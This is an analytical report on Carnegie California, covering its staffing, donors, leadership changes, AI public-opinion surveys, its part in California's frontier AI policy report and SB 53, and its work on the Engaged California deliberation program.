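Nine of the fifteen people listed are nonresident scholars, who are attached to the Endowment but normally have a main job elsewhere, often at a university. The office shares one of them, Gamboa, with the Endowment's climate program. Baer directs the Europe Program, Brown is a vice president for studies, and Kushida belongs to the Asia Program. Mayorkas, secretary of homeland security under President Biden, is a visitor. Only Klaus and Jordan clearly have their main post at Carnegie California.

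The core staff may be slightly larger than two, because the Endowment lists only experts, not everyone on the payroll. Hanan Coronado co-wrote the 2023 survey but appears on neither list. The staff is still plainly small, which is why the office hires YouGov to do the interviewing, shares authorship with people at other institutions and borrows scholars from the rest of the Endowment. This arrangement costs little and lets the office take up a new subject by adding someone to the list, as it could with Motomura and immigration law. It also weakens the case for a permanent office in Palo Alto, which rests on regular contact with the people who build the technology, because few of those listed are paid to work there every day.

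### A program with a seat in management

The Endowment classifies its operations in Europe, India, China and the Middle East as centers, along with the Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin. Carnegie California is a program, like the research groups in Washington. The Endowment's website lists Prism, a conference about ideas from outside Washington, under the Washington center. The Endowment has not explained the distinction, but the centers all work mainly outside the United States, where they may need their own legal status, which an office in California does not. Carnegie China, for example, is registered in Singapore.

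Klaus ranks higher than the label suggests. The 2024 report lists him among the thirteen members of the Endowment's management team. Of the five center directors, only Evan Feigenbaum of Carnegie China was also on the team, and he was a vice president too.

The Endowment's rule against taking institutional positions also applies to Carnegie California, so the call for a new Commerce Department office reflects only Frank and Jordan's views. The rule is easier to apply to papers than to projects, because when Carnegie California helps a city write its trade strategy, it in effect takes the view that the city should have one.

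### Money

In the year to June 2024, the office's first full year, three donors gave money specifically for Carnegie California, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an investor in AI companies, gave between $250,000 and $549,999. James and Priscilla Halper and Maurice and Helen Werdegar each gave between $5,000 and $24,999. Their gifts totaled between $260,000 and $600,000, or about 1 percent of the Endowment's operating expenses of $49.9 million. The office may also draw on general funds. The family foundation of Penny Pritzker, who had promised at the launch to support the office, gave the Endowment at least $1 million that year for general purposes.

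Hoffman's gift matters because the office works on AI policy and he has money in the industry. The Endowment does not let donors approve drafts, choose participants or influence findings, and there is no evidence that Hoffman tried. Still, the program is small and would lose nearly all its earmarked money if he stopped giving. OpenAI and Google also gave to the Endowment that year, though neither earmarked its gift for California.

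### The change of president

Cuéllar, who had promised the office before he became president, arranged to step down in July 2026 after nearly five years. The Carnegie Endowment named Avril Haines, director of national intelligence under Biden, as its eleventh president, effective September 28, about two weeks before the conference in Ojai. Klaus had been a consultant on the global trends forecast that came out in 2021, early in her tenure as director, though this does not mean the two worked together.

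The board's chair has also changed. Pritzker held the post at the launch, Catherine James Paglia took over in 2023, and the trustees have since elected Jane Hartley, a former ambassador. Of the three people who spoke for the office in the June 2023 announcement, only Klaus is still in the same post. Haines made a career in the federal government, so the office no longer has a president with Cuéllar's personal ties to the region. The office has little money of its own, so it depends on the president's support more than a center with local donors does.

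## What the office has done on artificial intelligence

Carnegie California does most of its AI work with partners, and its name appears on projects that others largely carried out. The AI surveys are its own work, but the state's 2025 report on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) came mainly from universities and other parts of the Endowment. The office also helped design Engaged California, a state-run program that gathers residents' views online.

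### The 2025 AI survey

The office asked some questions about AI in its 2023 and 2024 Global Affairs Surveys. In October 2025 it published a full survey on the subject, the *Carnegie California AI Survey*, by Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues. YouGov interviewed 1,601 adults in English or Spanish between June 27 and July 24, including an extra 101 current and former community college students. The margin of error was 3.4 percentage points. Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group, supported the work with a grant.

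The eighteen advisers had backgrounds in universities, think tanks, local government, advocacy, organized labor and other fields. None worked for a leading AI developer, which is a little surprising for an office in Palo Alto. This may have been deliberate, because the survey asked whether residents trusted AI companies.

Seventy percent of Californians considered AI important to the country's growth and competitiveness, but half expected it to worsen the job market in their part of the state within three years. Fewer workers feared for their own jobs, with 31 percent concerned about losing them to AI in that time and 64 percent not concerned. About half of workers thought AI in the workplace would leave them with fewer opportunities in the long run, and only 8 percent thought it would bring more. Fifty-eight percent were interested in training, but 17 percent had received any in the past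 year. Sixty-nine percent of all adults supported policies to protect workers from displacement, including 58 percent of Republicans.

Privacy was the most common worry, at 72 percent. More Californians were uncomfortable with the government using their personal information (76 percent) than with technology companies doing so (63 percent). Two-thirds did not want state and local agencies to use AI for decisions that directly affected them. Fifty-seven percent were very concerned about deepfakes and other AI-generated content in elections, and half were not confident they could tell it from real content. Men were more hopeful than women that AI could make them better-informed voters (41 percent to 25 percent).

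Fifty-three percent of residents strongly agreed that safety should come before innovation, and 3 percent strongly disagreed. The statement mentioned no downside to putting safety first, so it was easy to agree with. A more useful result is that 77 percent wanted the government to make AI companies test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm. Lawmakers were most concerned about AI's use in chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but only 38 percent of residents put this among their biggest worries, while 56 percent included the loss of human control of AI.

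At least one set of figures in the paper is wrong. Klaus and colleagues write that 97 percent of people aged 45 and older, and 69 percent of younger people, strongly agreed that making AI safe must be a nationwide effort. Both numbers are higher than the 67 percent of all adults who agreed at all. Someone may have added the percentages for separate age groups.

KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), a news story about the state government's systems, cited the survey as evidence of public opinion. The survey came out too late to influence SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, which Newsom had signed in late September.

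### The Bay Area and everyone else

Two weeks later, Klaus and Baldassare described the regional differences in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (2025). They wrote that residents of California's big coastal cities usually agree with one another on climate, migration and even foreign policy. But on AI and work, views in Los Angeles were closer to those in the Central Valley, the state's inland farming region, than to those in the San Francisco Bay Area.

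Fifty-five percent of Bay Area workers used AI at work daily or occasionally and 61 percent expected to use it more, compared with 44 and 48 percent statewide. More than half said that AI had changed their career plans or was making them think about their prospects. In Los Angeles, 57 percent expected fewer opportunities, the highest share of any region. Klaus and Baldassare point to Hollywood, where writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Bay Area residents were also more supportive of teaching about AI in schools and more hopeful that it could lead to better policy.

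Bay Area residents were more enthusiastic than other Californians, but they also worried more about bias, harmful content, false answers and a decline in the quality of work. Klaus and Baldassare attribute this worry to residents' greater exposure to the technology. That is plausible, though the Bay Area also has more graduates and high earners, who use AI more wherever they live. The region has about a fifth of the state's people, so its results probably rest on about 300 interviews, and small differences could be due to chance.

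Carnegie California's own survey suggests that daily experience of AI is least typical of the state in the region that includes Palo Alto, where the office is based. Its scholars therefore need the survey to learn what most Californians think.

### The 2026 survey and another poll

By late November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment had put a second AI survey, by Klaus, Baldassare, George and others, at the top of the office's web page. No outside account of its findings has surfaced. An April 2026 survey by another pollster, DHM Research, *Californians Are Using AI at Work, But Still Doubt Its Payoff*, gives some idea of what may have changed since the first round. The company questioned 500 adults on several of the same subjects.

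| Subject | Klaus and colleagues, summer 2025 | DHM Research, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use at work | 44% of workers use AI daily or occasionally | 54% of workers use AI at least sometimes |
| Own job | 31% of workers are concerned about losing it to AI within three years | 37% of workers think AI could replace it |
| Jobs in general | 50% expect AI to make the local job market worse within three years | 55% think the AI industry is hurting the availability of good-paying jobs |
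| State economy | 31% expect AI to make it worse within three years | 44% think the AI industry is hurting it |

Every figure is higher in 2026. The increase in use at work is probably real, given how quickly AI has spread, but the other increases are less certain. Klaus and colleagues asked for a forecast about AI, while DHM asked about the present effects of "the AI industry," which may make people think of particular companies. A worker can also think that AI could replace a job without being concerned that it will. On the state economy, 42 percent of people in the 2025 survey expected no change or didn't know, which left fewer to say that things would get worse.

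In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) found the same problem in five national surveys. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37 percent of people chose it. But more Americans were negative than positive in all five surveys, so the general mood does not depend on the wording.

DHM also asked who should make the rules for AI. Forty-two percent wanted California to lead even if its rules differed from federal ones, and 38 percent preferred national rules, which is close to a tie in a poll of 500 people. The office has argued since its founding that states should have a larger role in such questions, but Californians are divided over whether their state should lead on AI.

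### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Governor Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill on the safety of large AI models. The group released a draft for public comment in March 2025, which the Governor of California (2025) presented as a guide to "workable guardrails." The final version followed on June 17 (Governor of California, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, 2025). Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which might have prevented California from acting on the group's advice.

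Cuéllar led the work with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. He was the only one of the three whose listed affiliation was not a university. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) also lists Scott Singer as one of two lead writers and Jonathan Zittrain, who was also at Harvard, as a senior adviser. Both belonged to the Endowment's Technology and International Affairs Program, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and Singer specialized in frontier AI and US-China relations.

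Klaus was the office's only contributor to the report. The credits list him in the writing and editing group, below the lead writers and senior advisers, and no public record shows which parts he worked on. The office now displays the report first in its technology collection. It has some claim to do so because Klaus, its director, helped write or edit the report, but a visitor could easily conclude that Carnegie California produced it. The Endowment's larger contribution came from its president and its technology program.

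Chayes and colleagues argued that early policy choices matter because they are hard to reverse once a technology has spread. They also thought governments knew too little about what AI companies were doing, so they wanted developers to disclose more about their safety practices, testing and data. They called for outside experts to assess the models and for legal protection for whistleblowers. Companies would report harmful incidents to the government, and lawmakers could revise the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. They described this as a "trust-but-verify approach" and took no position on any particular bill.

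SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, follows much of this advice. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. In the law's opening findings, the legislature credits the working group with recommending sound principles for AI policy. This is good evidence that lawmakers used the report, but it does not show which provisions they would have left out without it.

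The idea for CalCompute, the law's planned public computing cluster for AI research, is older than the report by Chayes and colleagues. It was already in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The operators of an unofficial website that reposts the report go too far when they credit it with informing the law's plan for the cluster. In the office's 2025 survey, 45 percent of Californians supported such a cluster, including a majority of Democrats.

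The state has since moved toward verification. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations for independent oversight, enforceable safety standards and the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to turn them into law, saying that California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest. If he succeeds, SB 53 may look like a first step, roughly consistent with the expectation in the earlier report that rules would change with the technology.

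### Engaged California

George and Klaus argue in "AI and Democracy: Mapping the Intersections" that emerging AI technologies are becoming entangled with a crisis in democracy. Engaged California, a deliberative democracy program that the office was already helping the state design in 2024, gives the office a chance to find out whether the same technologies can also help democracy. The state modeled the program on Taiwan's use of online tools to find points of agreement among large numbers of people.

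Newsom announced the program in February 2025, after fires destroyed large parts of Altadena and Pacific Palisades in the Los Angeles area. The state had been developing it for about two years and chose recovery from the fires as its first subject. More than 3,000 affected residents received invitations, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. Between March and August they left more than 2,500 comments and cast 3,977 votes on policy options. The resulting action plan covers five main needs and contains 19 recommendations, by the governor's office's count. A second pilot asked state employees how to make government more efficient, and more than 1,450 took part.

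### Who did what

Public descriptions of the office's role differ slightly. The Governor of California's *California to launch first-in-the-nation digital democracy effort to improve public engagement* (2025) described two state bodies, the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Data and Innovation, as leading the program's development "in partnership with Carnegie California." A few weeks later, the California Office of Data and Innovation's *Engaged California* described the state office as the leader and the Endowment as one of its partners. Klaus described the role more modestly than the governor did, saying that Carnegie California was "providing our expertise to inform the development" of the program.

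His version fits the other evidence best. A columnist for democracy.community recalled that a friend at the Endowment's California program had asked him to advise the state while it was still building the platform. He was unpaid and spent much of his time on video calls, answering questions and connecting officials with experts in other countries. Micah Weinberg, a nonresident scholar at the office, "helped design Engaged California," according to the byline of a newspaper article he wrote with Jeffery Marino (Marino and Weinberg, 2026). Marino directs the state office and established the program.

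Carnegie California recruited advisers and helped with the design, while the state managed the program and published the results. In the California Office of Data and Innovation's *Engaging Californians*, the two partners called their work "a deep collaboration." That may well be true of the planning, but there is less evidence of Carnegie California's involvement in the day-to-day running.

### Weinberg's assessment of the pilot

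Weinberg's *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (2025) is the most detailed assessment of the fire pilot. He thought the state had moved quickly to hear from survivors and had kept the discussion of a painful subject civil. He also praised the state's use of AI to sort long comments into recommendations that readers could trace back to what people had written.

His criticisms are more informative. He wrote that the pilot had only "reasonable success" in reaching a mix of people, and that a short exchange of written comments is usually not enough to settle difficult trade-offs. He recommended some random selection of participants, payment for their time, longer discussions with trained facilitators, public reports on what officials did with the advice, and independent evaluation. His own article was not an independent evaluation because he had helped design the program, which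 he did not mention in it. He also wrote that such tools translate public input "directly into coordinated action," but he gave no example of a decision that officials changed because of the pilot.

### The statewide round on AI

The third round opened to every Californian on May 7, 2026, with a questionnaire on how AI was affecting their work and what the government should do about it. It closed on July 2, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The state then held small online discussions, choosing participants by lottery from volunteers. It planned for these groups to reflect the state's workforce, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026).

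The new design met some of Weinberg's criticisms. Participants talked to one another live and were chosen partly by lottery, though only from among people who had signed up. Newsom also gave the results a formal use in advance through his May 21 executive order, which told state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable." That wording leaves agencies plenty of room to decline. It is unknown whether the state made these changes because of Weinberg's advice.

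Twelve days after the launch, Weinberg (2026) argued in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions still lacked the capacity to govern this kind of AI-assisted deliberation properly. In another commentary, he wrote that people need to know the models are passing on human concerns in human words, not generating their own. He has reason to worry, since only 23 percent of Californians in the office's survey thought that technologies like AI could play a productive role in democratic processes, and 47 percent thought they would not.

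State researchers and data scientists were to analyze the responses, and Marino expected to publish the report in September, according to Government Technology. Newsom announced it on October 13. More than 2,700 people took part, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*, in which the state thanks another group, Public Democracy LA, for its help. The governor's announcement still named Carnegie California first among the partners developing the program, but there is no sign that the office wrote the report or analyzed the responses.

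Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). One participant wanted companies to test their models for bias before releasing them, and another asked for more openness about data centers.

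Jobs are missing from that list, although the questionnaire was about work. The inclusion of the environment is also surprising, because in the office's 2025 survey only 35 percent of Californians counted AI's effects on the climate and environment among their greatest concerns, fewer than for almost any other risk. Opinion may have changed as companies built more data centers. People who volunteer for a state website may also care more about the environment than most Californians, or asking what the government should do may bring out different answers from asking what people fear. The office's survey used a weighted sample, so it is the better guide to what Californians as a whole think, while Engaged California is more useful for learning what people propose once they have had time to discuss a problem.
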